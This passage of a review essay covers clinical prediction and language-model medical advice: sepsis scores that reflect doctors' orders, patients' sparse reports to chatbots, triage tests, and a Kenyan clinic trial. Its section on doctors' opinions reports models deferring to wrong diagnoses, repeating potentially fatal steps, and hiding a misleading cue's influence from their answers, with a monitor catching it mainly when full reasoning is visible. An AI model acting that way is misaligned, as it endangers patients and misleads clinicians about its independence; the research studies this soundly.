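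In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) came closer to a full prediction program by training models on 42.9 million hospital admissions. The models used demographic details, facts known at admission, and the items billed on the first day. The bill shows that a patient had a troponin test, which detects heart damage, but not the result. These models predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published model that used the complete record, including results and notes. For predicting a long stay, the AUCs were 0.82 and 0.86. A model can evidently predict well with almost no information about the patient's body except what doctors chose to do about it. But age and the other facts known at admission supplied most of the accuracy, so the 0.89 doesn't measure the value of doctors' decisions alone.

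### The second version

Epic released a new model in 2022. According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, it relied less on antibiotic orders, and Epic now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Epic also replaced its definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3, an international standard. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still had the old one.

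The new model is clearly better than the old one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, including Michigan. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model on the same visits. Using only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture barely lowered the new model's AUC, to between 0.80 and 0.90. For the cases it caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors acted, depending on the health system. False alarms remained common, and with the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

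Doctors' decisions still affect these figures in two ways. First, Sepsis-3, as researchers apply it to records, requires both a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody suspected counts as not having had it. If a model correctly flagged that patient, the alert would count as a false alarm. Second, Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the definition within that hour and had no blood count, which removed 30.1% of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

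The alerts in that study were live, so they could have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that later counted as sepsis. The rate of recorded sepsis did not rise, which makes a large effect unlikely. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by running the new model on 198,494 visits in Massachusetts without showing anyone the scores. The AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89, and it did not fall when they counted only scores from before blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. It fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. At Michigan, lactate had been the most common first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis, so the new model may still rely partly on doctors' suspicions. The fall is hard to interpret, though, because a measure that is more sensitive to false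 alarms improved as the AUC fell.

The AUC of 0.89 also includes many easy cases. In about two thirds of the visits, the emergency department sent the patient home, and very few of these patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, for whom sepsis is harder to predict, the AUC was 0.75.

A warning can come before a patient meets the Sepsis-3 definition and still come after a good doctor would have acted. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read accounts based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the patient met the definition.

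### When a doctor's suspicion is useful information

Agniel and colleagues don't want programs to ignore the traces that doctors' decisions leave in data. A doctor who orders a test at 4 am has usually examined the patient and heard their complaint, and the order may be the only sign in the data of what the doctor concluded. Leaving out such orders would make many predictions worse.

The usefulness of a score that reflects doctors' concern depends largely on who receives it. A manager planning intensive care beds, or a pharmacist who has never met the patient, can learn something from it. This may be one reason the first Epic model seems to have helped some hospitals despite its poor accuracy. AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes* describes a randomised test on about 600 emergency patients, in which alerts to pharmacists got antibiotics to patients sooner. The account comes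 from people who had introduced the system themselves. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny*, Epic pointed to published results from other hospitals, including 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis. Kamran and colleagues cite a different study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

The score can mislead the doctor who placed the order if it looks like a second opinion. Suppose a doctor examines a patient, puts the chance of sepsis at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) and orders a blood culture. The order triples the program's estimate of the odds. If the doctor takes this as fresh evidence and triples the odds too, the chance rises to 43%, although nobody has learned anything new about the patient. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a related problem, in which a test comes back normal and the doctor rules out the disease, but the model still reports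 a high risk because the doctor ordered the test.

Alerts are most needed for patients nobody is worried about yet, whose records contain no traces of a doctor's suspicion for a model to use. Prasad and colleagues designed a model for this situation. It used only age, sex and the vital signs that nurses take from nearly everyone on arrival, and its AUC was 0.77 on patients it had not been trained on. A second model, which also used whether the patient had a major long-term illness and the answers to three yes-or-no questions, reached 0.83. Reviewers had answered the questions afterwards from the notes made on arrival. In an emergency department, a nurse or doctor would have to answer them, perhaps only for patients with abnormal vital signs, and automatic access to the record was supposed to remove this kind of work.

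## How patients describe symptoms to chatbots

Patients who consult a chatbot at home decide for themselves what to tell it, because no nurse or doctor is there to choose the questions. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots that advise patients how urgently to seek care, cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those who used AI for this, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional. At that stage, the chatbot may have little information beyond what the patient has typed.

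### Why patients leave out important facts

A symptom helps with a diagnosis when it makes one condition more likely than another, so people who don't know which conditions are possible can't tell which of their symptoms matter. The woman in the first example, whose headache peaked within seconds, had no reason to mention the speed unless she knew that a sudden headache can mean bleeding around the brain. Absent symptoms are even harder to volunteer. A doctor who suspects meningitis wants to know whether the patient's neck is stiff, but few people with a headache would think to say that their neck feels normal.

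Doctors ask patients for the details they need. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) points out that health professionals are trained and examined in taking a history, while lay people may not know what to share. One woman interviewed for the paper said that one of her main difficulties was "trying to figure out the level of information that I need to give".

Patients mention some facts only after the chatbot has answered. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of real health conversations with chatbots, describes a patient who asked how to lower a laboratory value. The patient mentioned only later that a clinician had called the problem genetic and said nothing could be done about it. A doctor would probably have asked at the start what other clinicians had said.

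### Reports written for a chatbot and for a doctor

People may also tell a chatbot less than they would tell a doctor. The University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026) describes an experiment led by the psychologists Moritz Reis and Wilfried Kunde. They asked 500 people to write reports of unusual headaches and flu-like symptoms, and led them to believe that either a chatbot or a doctor would read them. The reports for the chatbot were shorter, averaging 228.7 characters against 255.6, and less suitable for judging how urgently the writer needed care. They were less suitable even when participants had the symptoms at the time, so role-playing alone doesn't explain that difference.

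A gap of 27 characters is about five words. That is enough for a decisive fact, such as "It came on within seconds" (25 characters), but the missing text could also be polite phrases. The lower suitability suggests that at least some of it was useful. It is unclear how much useful information was lost, because the university's account gives neither the scoring method nor the size of the drop.

Reis and Kunde's team think the difference between the two sets of reports is large enough to cause wrong advice, but the experiment measured only the reports, not any advice based on them. A chatbot might have reached the same conclusion from both sets, or asked for the missing details.

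The researchers suggest several reasons why people wrote less for the chatbot. Many people assume that AI matches patients to standard patterns and can't recognize what is particular to each patient. Others may worry about privacy or doubt that AI can diagnose them. The researchers recommend showing users examples of good descriptions and programming chatbots to ask for missing details.

### Chatbots that ask for missing details

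Sayres and colleagues at Google had already tried the second of these remedies. They ran four studies in which 163 people in total used chatbots for their own health questions. The first study compared a chatbot that answered immediately with one that asked questions for several turns before answering, and eight of ten people preferred the one that asked questions.

In the next study, however, the chatbot gave longer replies, with its questions sometimes at the end and sometimes in the middle, and only one of ten people answered them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one man took them as "rhetorical questions to consider". After a third study compared screen layouts, the team chose two columns, with the questions in the main conversation and the chatbot's best answer so far beside it. They called this version the Wayfinding AI.

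In the last study, 130 people used both the Wayfinding AI and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the ordinary Google model it was based on, in random order and without being told which was which. In the conversations that people agreed to share, the Wayfinding AI asked a question in about 96% of its first replies, compared with about 10% for Gemini. When people asked what was causing their symptoms, their conversations with the Wayfinding AI were also longer, averaging 5.0 turns compared with 3.3 for Gemini.

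Participants preferred the Wayfinding AI for its helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, its understanding of their goals and how well it tailored the conversation to them. They had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency or which chatbot they would choose next time. The two chatbots also had different screen layouts, so the questions may not fully explain these preferences.

These results show what people liked, but nobody checked whether the Wayfinding AI's answers were more accurate. People could easily prefer a chatbot without getting more accurate answers from it. One man in the first study felt more confident in a chatbot because it asked for more information before answering, and that confidence could make people check the chatbot's answers less closely even if the answers are no better.

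*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), also from Google, did measure accuracy. The researchers randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five chatbots. One was Gemini 2.0 Flash with almost no special instructions, so users decided what to tell it. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible conditions. Two covered the standard topics of a medical history, such as when the symptoms began and what makes them worse, and two chose their own questions. The researchers counted a list as correct if its first five conditions included the diagnosis that the user said a health professional had given them.

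The two chatbots that covered the standard topics were right in 77.5% of cases, compared with 72.1% for the two that chose their own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Breda and colleagues report that accuracy was on average 27.57% higher with an interview than without one. Accuracy without an interview was therefore roughly 59% if the gain is relative, or about 47% if it is in percentage points.

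This is stronger evidence than the preference study, but it has weaknesses. Users reported the diagnoses themselves, and some were probably wrong or out of date. About 40,000 people enrolled, but only 13,917 completed a conversation and 1,228 reported a usable diagnosis. If long interviews put off people with vague complaints, the chatbots that interviewed users would have been left with easier cases. Longer conversations could also have improved the model's reasoning, in addition to giving it more information. The extra information is the more likely explanation, since Llama 4 Scout's accuracy doubled in the experiment by Ravenda and colleagues when it received questions and answers that another model had collected.

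The groups in the Fitbit study did not differ in medical knowledge. Users had useful facts and gave them when a chatbot asked. Some of the unreliability that seems to come from users therefore comes from chatbots not asking for information, which developers can fix. The Leeds form similarly helped junior doctors by listing what to find out.

Breda and colleagues also had family doctors read 517 of the conversations and list the five most likely diagnoses for each. The chatbots' lists included the correct diagnosis more often. The doctors couldn't ask questions of their own, so the result shows only that the chatbots drew better conclusions from the same text.

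### Questions about things the chatbot cannot see

A chatbot can ask for a fact only if it recognises that the fact is missing. In *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need*, Bali, Arakawa and colleagues (2026) tested this with 73 skin cancer patients, who practised dressing a mock wound in 14 steps while wearing a smartwatch and talking to a voice assistant. A researcher secretly operated the assistant, which had no camera.

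The patients asked 171 questions, of which 160 needed a reply. Answering 67 of these (41.9%) required knowledge of the procedure and also of the patient's situation, such as what the patient was holding, how the dressing looked or what the patient had already done. One patient asked "Is this the tape?" and another asked whether a piece of dressing was the right size. The researchers had not told patients what the assistant could perceive, so some may have left out a description because they assumed it could see, rather than because they did not know which details mattered.

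Bali and colleagues then gave the same questions to seven language models. The models often confirmed things they could not see. When a patient asked "This is Vaseline, right?", one model replied that it appeared to be and told the patient to open the packet. The researchers, with help from a medical professional, wrote their own answer, which was that the Vaseline came in a labelled packet. That reply is safe without being a refusal, because the patient can read the label. Their answer about the size of the dressing was that it should cover the whole wound.

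Given only the conversation, the models made an error in 68% of replies on average. Adding the full procedure lowered this to 63%, and adding a four-page handout on wound care lowered it to 55%. The extra context was clinical guidance, and no version included information about what was in the patient's hand, so the improvement shows the value of medical knowledge rather than of better information from the patient.

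Giving the models the full procedure also caused a new kind of mistake. In 35 replies, they started mentioning a later step before the patient had finished the current one, and they stopped doing so in only seven. The procedure included the later steps, but the models still lacked information about how far the patient had got.

In the version with the most guidance, though, only about a third of the errors involved missing facts, with the model either assuming something it hadn't seen or moving on too soon. For most models, the most common error was bad advice, such as saying that a particular side of the dressing had to face the wound when either would do. GPT-4o graded the replies, and on a sample it agreed with human reviewers about 84% of the time on whether a reply contained an error.

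The models were also old. Bali and colleagues repeated the test with six models, three of them newer, and told them not to assume anything they couldn't observe. The average error rate was still 47.5%, but none of the six is among the strongest models of late 2026, which may do much better.

### ChatGPT Health on complete cases

If a chatbot fails when it has all the facts, the patient's description is not the cause. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's health service for the public within days of its launch in January 2026. According to their records, it was running on a small model, GPT-5 mini. They wrote 60 cases and made 16 versions of each by varying details such as the patient's race and gender. ChatGPT Health had to choose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing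 one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now.

ChatGPT Health recommended care that was too slow in 51.6% of its answers to the emergency cases. This widely reported figure comes from 33 of 64 answers about two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acid build up in the blood. The researchers later added four textbook emergencies (stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and ChatGPT Health sent all of those patients to the emergency department. Each condition had one version with measurements, such as vital signs and laboratory results, and one with only symptoms and history.

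| Emergency | Too slow, with measurements | Too slow, with symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Four textbook emergencies | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The versions with measurements were far more complete than what most patients would type. The asthma case included the patient's oxygen level, breathing rate, pulse, carbon dioxide level, peak flow (how fast the patient can breathe out) and personal best peak flow. It also included the fact that four uses of an inhaler had brought only partial relief. ChatGPT Health usually advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, often because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

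In these cases, the model had good information but misjudged it. In the diabetic case, some answers correctly named early or mild ketoacidosis but didn't treat it as an emergency. Some also cited normal potassium and kidney results as reassuring. The extra facts were true, but they seem to have led the model to understate the danger.

Ramaswamy and colleagues argued in their replies to the journal's reviewers that real users, with messier descriptions, were unlikely to get better results. ChatGPT Health did better on the diabetic case with fewer facts, which gives some reason to doubt this, but that is only one case in slightly different versions. Real users can also answer questions, whereas the prompt in this test told the model to choose a letter even if it would normally ask for more information. According to Pulse Today, OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect how people typically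 use the service.

Missing measurements mattered much more when patients weren't very ill. For four conditions that needed only monitoring at home, ChatGPT Health recommended unnecessary care in 95.3% of answers when given only symptoms and history, and in 34.4% when also given measurements. Describing symptoms more carefully would not have closed this gap, because people at home rarely have laboratory results.

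### The same cases with other models

The 51.6% also depends on how the researchers asked the question and scored the answer. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, took one version of each of the 60 cases and gave it to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, both in its original wording and in a rewrite that kept all the facts but sounded like a patient. For each wording, the models either chose a letter or answered in ordinary prose, which two of the six, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then converted into a letter.

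| Wording of the case | Form of answer | Correct, all 60 cases | Too slow, asthma and ketoacidosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Prose | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's style | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient's style | Prose | 78.7% | 50% |

When the models had to choose a lettered answer, the patient's writing style did not make them less accurate. This differs from the ten-point loss in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, possibly because these models are stronger. The result suggests that patients don't need to write like doctors as long as they include the right facts, which is harder.

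The 50% in the last row is less alarming than it looks, because every answer scored as too slow still advised care within 48 hours, and many were more urgent than that. When the diabetic patient's case included no measurements, the models typically said to check blood sugar and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The scorers recorded only the main recommendation, as instructed, so many of these answers counted as failures. But asking for a blood sugar reading is reasonable when the case omits it, and someone who knows they have type 1 diabetes probably has a meter.

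Across all the cases written in the patient's style, 60% of the prose answers made the advice conditional on facts the model didn't have, and 37% asked the patient a direct question. That 37% is well above the 10% for Gemini 2.5 Flash in the Wayfinding study. Newer models may be getting better at asking questions without special instructions, although the studies counted questions differently and used different prompts.

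The asthma case is harder to settle. With the measurements and the original prompt, all six models sent the patient to the emergency department every time, so ChatGPT Health's failure on the same facts looks like a weakness of that product rather than of language models in general. But a doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues disagreed that the patient had to go to the emergency department at once. The three doctors who set the original answers had cited treatment guidelines and agreed closely with one another. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 answers counted as too slow, so much of the 51.6% depends on which doctors are right.

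Fraile Navarro and colleagues want future tests to let the model ask questions and receive scripted answers. *CARE-Bench* partly does this by revealing each case in stages, to see whether the advice changes as the patient discloses more. Scripted answers would show whether a chatbot asks for the blood sugar reading and uses it properly, but only a trial with real people could show how often patients have a meter, take the reading and report it correctly.

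## How doctors' opinions change a language model's advice

Patients often don't know which facts a chatbot needs. Doctors are better at supplying them, but they may add their own opinion of what is wrong. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured how such opinions change a model's advice, using 61 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between January 2024 and January 2026. The models read each case without the hospital doctors' discussion of it, then gave a ranked list of three to seven possible diagnoses and recommended next steps.

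The team tested eight models, some at several settings for how much they reason before answering, for a total of 21 configurations. Each configuration answered every case 20 times in each of three conditions. In the first, the model had only the case. In the second, it also had an expert's diagnoses and next steps, taken from the journal's discussion. In the third, it had the opinion of an imaginary doctor who had missed the diagnosis. The researchers made this misleading opinion by deleting the correct diagnosis from the expert's list and replacing the next steps with poor ones.

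One patient had pernicious anaemia, in which the body cannot absorb vitamin B12. The expert listed this among six possible diagnoses and recommended measuring B12. The misleading version listed only the other five and recommended high-dose steroids, broad-spectrum antibiotics, a full-body CT scan and sending the patient home with iron tablets. The facts about the patient were the same in all three experimental conditions, and the model was instructed to do its own analysis and not to mimic the doctor.

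### Effects on the diagnosis

The expert's opinion raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average, and all 21 configurations improved. The misleading opinion lowered that share by 5.4 points on average. Its effect ranged from a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of 29.8 points, and the loss was statistically significant in 14 configurations.

| Model | Case only | With expert opinion | With misleading opinion |
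|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 91.7% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.5% | 87.4% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 75.5% | 95.8% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 82.5% | 96.8% | 80.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.5% | 89.8% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 78.9% | 88.1% | 79.1% |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the oldest models in the test, lost the most accuracy. GPT-4o included the correct diagnosis less than half as often after reading the opinion of a doctor who had missed it. The doctor's misleading list contained no false facts, but a model that copies five diagnoses from it has little room to add its own.

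Some models may have seen these cases in training, which would tend to hide steering because a model that has memorized the answer is harder to mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 7.5 points on cases published after its training data ended and none on earlier ones. But GPT-5 with high reasoning showed the opposite pattern, so memorization doesn't explain the results in general.

### Harmful suggestions

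Clinicians rated 246 of the misleading next steps as potentially harmful, including 27 that could cause death. The table shows how many of them the models repeated.

| Potential harm | All configurations, at least once in 20 runs | All configurations, in most runs | GPT-4o, at least once | Gemini 3 Pro (high reasoning), at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% | 89.8% | 39.0% |
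| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% | 87.9% | 34.3% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% | 90.2% | 31.1% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

Most configurations repeated the more dangerous suggestions less often, but GPT-4o repeated most of them at every level of harm.

The "at least once" figures exaggerate the doctor's influence, because a model can recommend a harmful step even without seeing the doctor's opinion. Lopez and colleagues also measured how much more often the harmful steps appeared when the model was given the misleading opinion. The share of these steps that appeared in an average answer rose by 34.2 percentage points for GPT-4o. For Gemini 3 Pro it rose by about half a point at most, so Gemini would apparently have recommended nearly all of its harmful steps without the opinion.

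### How much of the expert gain is repetition

The expert's list contained the correct diagnosis, so a model could improve its score just by copying the list. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate copying from better reasoning, but some of their results suggest a lot of copying. The share of answers that had at least three diagnoses in common with the expert's list rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. GPT-4o scored 22 points below Gemini 3 Pro without the list but overtook it with the list. After being given the list, Llama 3.3 included the correct diagnosis in 87.4% of its answers, but when asked to choose the most likely diagnosis from its own answer, it picked the correct one only 38.1% of the time.

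Copying is not the whole explanation, because all 21 configurations also ranked the correct diagnosis first more often. A model that only copied six diagnoses would have no basis for ranking the correct one first. It may be easier to recognise the right answer in a list than to think of it. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found some support for this by giving models a full case followed by other people's opinions. GPT-5-mini was right 59.4% of the time when the opinion named only a wrong diagnosis, and 82.9% when it named both the wrong diagnosis and the right one. Accuracy fell to 62.4% when the prompt added that only one of five clinicians supported the right one.

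The 20.4-point gain is worth less to patients than its size suggests, because the doctor already had the correct diagnosis in mind. Advice matters most when the doctor has missed the diagnosis, and in those cases the doctor's opinion made most of the models worse. Subtracting the 5.4-point loss from the gain therefore doesn't show that sharing an opinion helps overall.

### Why the second opinion is not independent

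A doctor who asks a model "Do you agree?" at least knows that the model has seen the doctor's opinion. The opinion's influence on the answer is harder to notice when the model presents the doctor's diagnosis as its own analysis.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which seventy doctors worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. In one group, the model answered first. In the other, the doctors wrote their own answers and pasted them in with the case. The model had instructions to complete an independent analysis before considering the doctor's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, and 3% of the time when it had not.

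A person could follow that instruction by waiting to read the doctor's answers, but the model had them in its context from the start, and anything in the context can affect what it writes.

A model's answer often doesn't show what influenced it. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added one misleading sentence to multiple-choice medical questions. The sentence either gave invented evidence for a wrong answer or just asserted that the wrong answer was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong answer 21% of the time with the invented evidence and 49% of the time with the assertion. In a subset of 1,153 questions, 87% of its responses to the assertion didn't mention it, and most of those responses chose the wrong answer.

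A second AI model that looked for this kind of influence caught 78% of the affected decisions, with 5% false alarms, when it could read another model's full reasoning. It caught at most 32% when it could read only the visible answers. The companies behind the leading models don't release the full reasoning, so a doctor usually sees only the answer.

A model's second opinion is less useful to a doctor when it isn't independent of the doctor's own. Suppose a patient has one of two diseases, the doctor picks the right one 70% of the time, and the model working alone does so 80% of the time, with unrelated mistakes. If they agree, the chance that they are right is 0.56/(0.56 + 0.06), or about 90%. Now suppose the model adopts the doctor's answer in half of the cases. The chance that they are right when they agree falls to 78%, but a doctor who thinks the model is independent will still believe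 it is 90%. The doctor's opinion is being counted twice, as it is when a sepsis score rises because the doctor ordered a test. The model also catches fewer mistakes. Of 30 wrong diagnoses in 100 patients, it would disagree with 24 if it were independent, but with only 12 if it copied half the time.

### Tests with real doctors' answers and other models

The misleading opinions in the main experiment were artificial, so Lopez and colleagues also gave GPT-4o 25 answers, covering five cases, from doctors in the Everett trial who had missed the diagnosis. In three cases GPT-4o always included the correct diagnosis, with or without the doctor's answer. Adding the doctor's answer lowered its success rate from 100% to 77.5% in another case and from 90.0% to 2.2% in the last. Across all 500 runs the rate fell from 96.4% to 61.2%, but nine of the 25 answers concerned the last case, so the overall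 figure depends heavily on it.

Fang and colleagues tested whether it matters who gives the opinion. They gave seven models 1,035 cases, asked for a diagnosis, then attributed the same wrong diagnosis either to experienced clinicians or to neighbours with no medical training. Every model was less accurate when the wrong diagnosis was attributed to clinicians, by 4.6 to 38.2 points. The two prompts also differed in other wording, but when the researchers changed only the description of the source, GPT-5-mini still scored 64.9% when the source was clinicians and 71.8% when it was neighbours.

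Giving more weight to a clinician is often sensible, but here the models already had the full case, and the clinicians added no new findings. The four models trained for medicine were among the most easily swayed. On medical exam cases, Med42-70B was right 55.2% of the time after reading the neighbours' opinion and 17.5% of the time after reading the clinicians'.

Models can also change their diagnosis without adopting the one suggested to them. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tested newer models with simulated patients who pressed a mistaken belief over three turns. When the belief resembled the correct diagnosis, GPT-5.6 Luna adopted it in 15.7% of conversations but changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5%. Some of those changes may be ordinary variation between a model's answers, but counting only cases where the model agrees with the user could miss much of the effect.

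These experiments all used written or simulated cases, so they don't show how often steering harms patients. In real care, doctors' opinions are longer and messier, and doctors sometimes ignore even good advice. The strongest models of late 2026 may also resist misleading opinions better, as Gemini 3 Pro did.

### More reasoning, repeated runs and admitting doubt

Lopez and colleagues tested three remedies that don't require retraining the model. The first was to let it reason longer. GPT-5's loss from the misleading opinion fell from 10.4 points without reasoning to 1.7 at the highest setting, and Qwen3's fell from 11.7 to 3.9. Claude Sonnet 4.5's loss varied between 1.6 and 4.9 points, with no clear benefit from more reasoning.

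More reasoning also made GPT-5 harder to correct. In a separate test, each model chose a final diagnosis and a doctor then argued for a different one. When GPT-5 was right and the doctor wrong, it kept its diagnosis 54.3% of the time without reasoning and 93.8% with high reasoning. But when GPT-5 was wrong and the doctor right, it accepted the correction 86.4% of the time without reasoning and only 26.3% with high reasoning. GPT-4o switched to the doctor's diagnosis almost every time, whoever was right.

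The second remedy was majority voting. The researchers ran each case 20 times and kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the answers. With voting, the models repeated 5.3% of the potentially fatal suggestions, down from 32.1%, but they also lost 20.5% of the expert's helpful steps. This comparison overstates the benefit of voting, because the 32.1% includes any suggestion that appeared even once in 20 answers, and a doctor would normally see only one answer. Voting also can't remove an error that a model makes consistently. GPT-4o still repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal suggestions in most of its runs.

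The third remedy was to tell the model that the doctor suspected errors in their own reasoning, and to ask it not to let that reasoning affect its conclusions. The researchers tried this on GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and the models recovered the correct diagnoses they had missed because of the misleading opinion. When given that opinion, Claude included the correct diagnosis in 73.0% of answers with the warning, up from 67.3% without it. Describing the user as an inexperienced clinician who often made mistakes had a similar effect.

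The misleading version of the "unsure" message in the published example includes pernicious anaemia, the correct answer, which appears to be a mistake. The mistake is probably only in the example, because if the experiment had accidentally used expert lists, Claude should have scored close to 90%, as it did with the expert's opinion.

Models told to ignore the doctor were still influenced by the doctor's opinion. The expert's list helped all three models about as much as it did without the warning, so they could not have been ignoring it. The warning seems to have made them more selective about which suggestions they used, but it did little to stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous ones. GPT-5 repeated 40.7% of the potentially fatal suggestions at least once without a warning, and between 37.0% and 51.9% with the different warnings.

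### Asking the model first

The doctor can instead give the model only the facts and withhold their opinion until it has answered, so that the opinion can't influence the first answer. If the doctor then shares the opinion and the model changes its answer, the doctor can see the change and ask what justified it.

The risk is that the model will influence the doctor instead. The trial by Everett and colleagues found no overall harm from this. Doctors who saw the model's answer first scored 85%, those who saw it second scored 82%, and doctors without AI scored 75%. The three-point difference between the AI groups could be due to chance, but the group that saw the model's answer first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. They also took about a minute less per case, although this too could be due to chance. But the model alone scored 87%, so doctors who followed it would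 usually have done well. The trial provides less evidence about what happens when the model is wrong.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a model's help. But when a doctor's unaided answer was right and the model's was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time.

Doctors may be able to protect themselves by reaching their own diagnosis before they read the model's. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that clinicians in a dermatology study were resilient to incorrect AI explanations. One of the researchers said this was because the clinicians already had a diagnosis in mind, whereas non-experts used the explanation to form an opinion.

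It is therefore probably best for the doctor to write down a diagnosis, give the model only the facts, and then compare the two answers. This takes time, and a busy doctor may skip the first step. Some doctors already do part of this. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of general practice trainees in Germany, participants typically worked out their own ideas first and then used a language model to check them. The check is less useful if they include those ideas in the question.

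Withholding the diagnosis doesn't remove all of the doctor's influence, because the doctor still chooses which facts to report. It can also lose information if the diagnosis reflects something the doctor noticed but didn't write down, such as how ill the patient looked. If the model works from the medical record, it may be impossible to get its answer before it receives a doctor's diagnosis, because the notes often already contain one.

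## A trial of AI advice based on clinicians' notes in Kenya

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a language model on real visits rather than written cases. The two studies covered almost 50,000 visits. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree and often have no senior colleague to consult.

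Penda's adviser, AI Consult, runs on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. It uses only what the clinician enters in the electronic health record, so poor notes could limit its advice. Clinicians can also ignore good advice, and Penda collected enough data to roughly compare the two problems.

### What AI Consult receives

The first version of the software ran when the clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. The second, introduced in January 2025, runs automatically. Whenever the clinician finishes one part of the record and moves on, it sends GPT-4o the details of the visit so far, without the patient's name (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*).

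| Part just finished | What GPT-4o newly receives | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Main complaint | Age, sex, any recorded pregnancy, vital signs, complaint | Missing or alarming measurements |
| Clinical notes | History and examination, as typed | Gaps and contradictions |
| Investigations | Tests ordered and their results | Whether the tests suit the case |
| Diagnosis | The clinician's diagnosis | Whether it fits the findings |
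| Medications | Drugs and referrals | Safety and agreement with guidelines |

The reply takes less than three seconds on average and consists of a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge, but they can then continue without changing anything.

The model cannot hear the patient or look at a rash, and it does not receive notes from earlier visits. It can spot a contradiction, such as "no fever" beside a temperature of 40°C. But if the clinician types that the patient's neck is soft, the model cannot tell whether anyone examined the neck. It also has the clinician's diagnosis in its context when it assesses that diagnosis, so its agreement is not an independent second opinion. Neither Penda study measured how much the clinician's diagnosis influenced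 the model's assessment.

### Fewer errors in the notes

From late January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report on 39,849 visits, but the two groups they list add up to 39,579. Some of the researchers work for Penda and others for OpenAI, which paid for the study.

A panel of 108 doctors, who knew nothing about the tool, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits on a five-point scale. The researchers counted the two lowest scores as errors. After a month in which clinicians got used to the tool, those who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. They also made 32% fewer errors in taking the history and 10% fewer in choosing tests.

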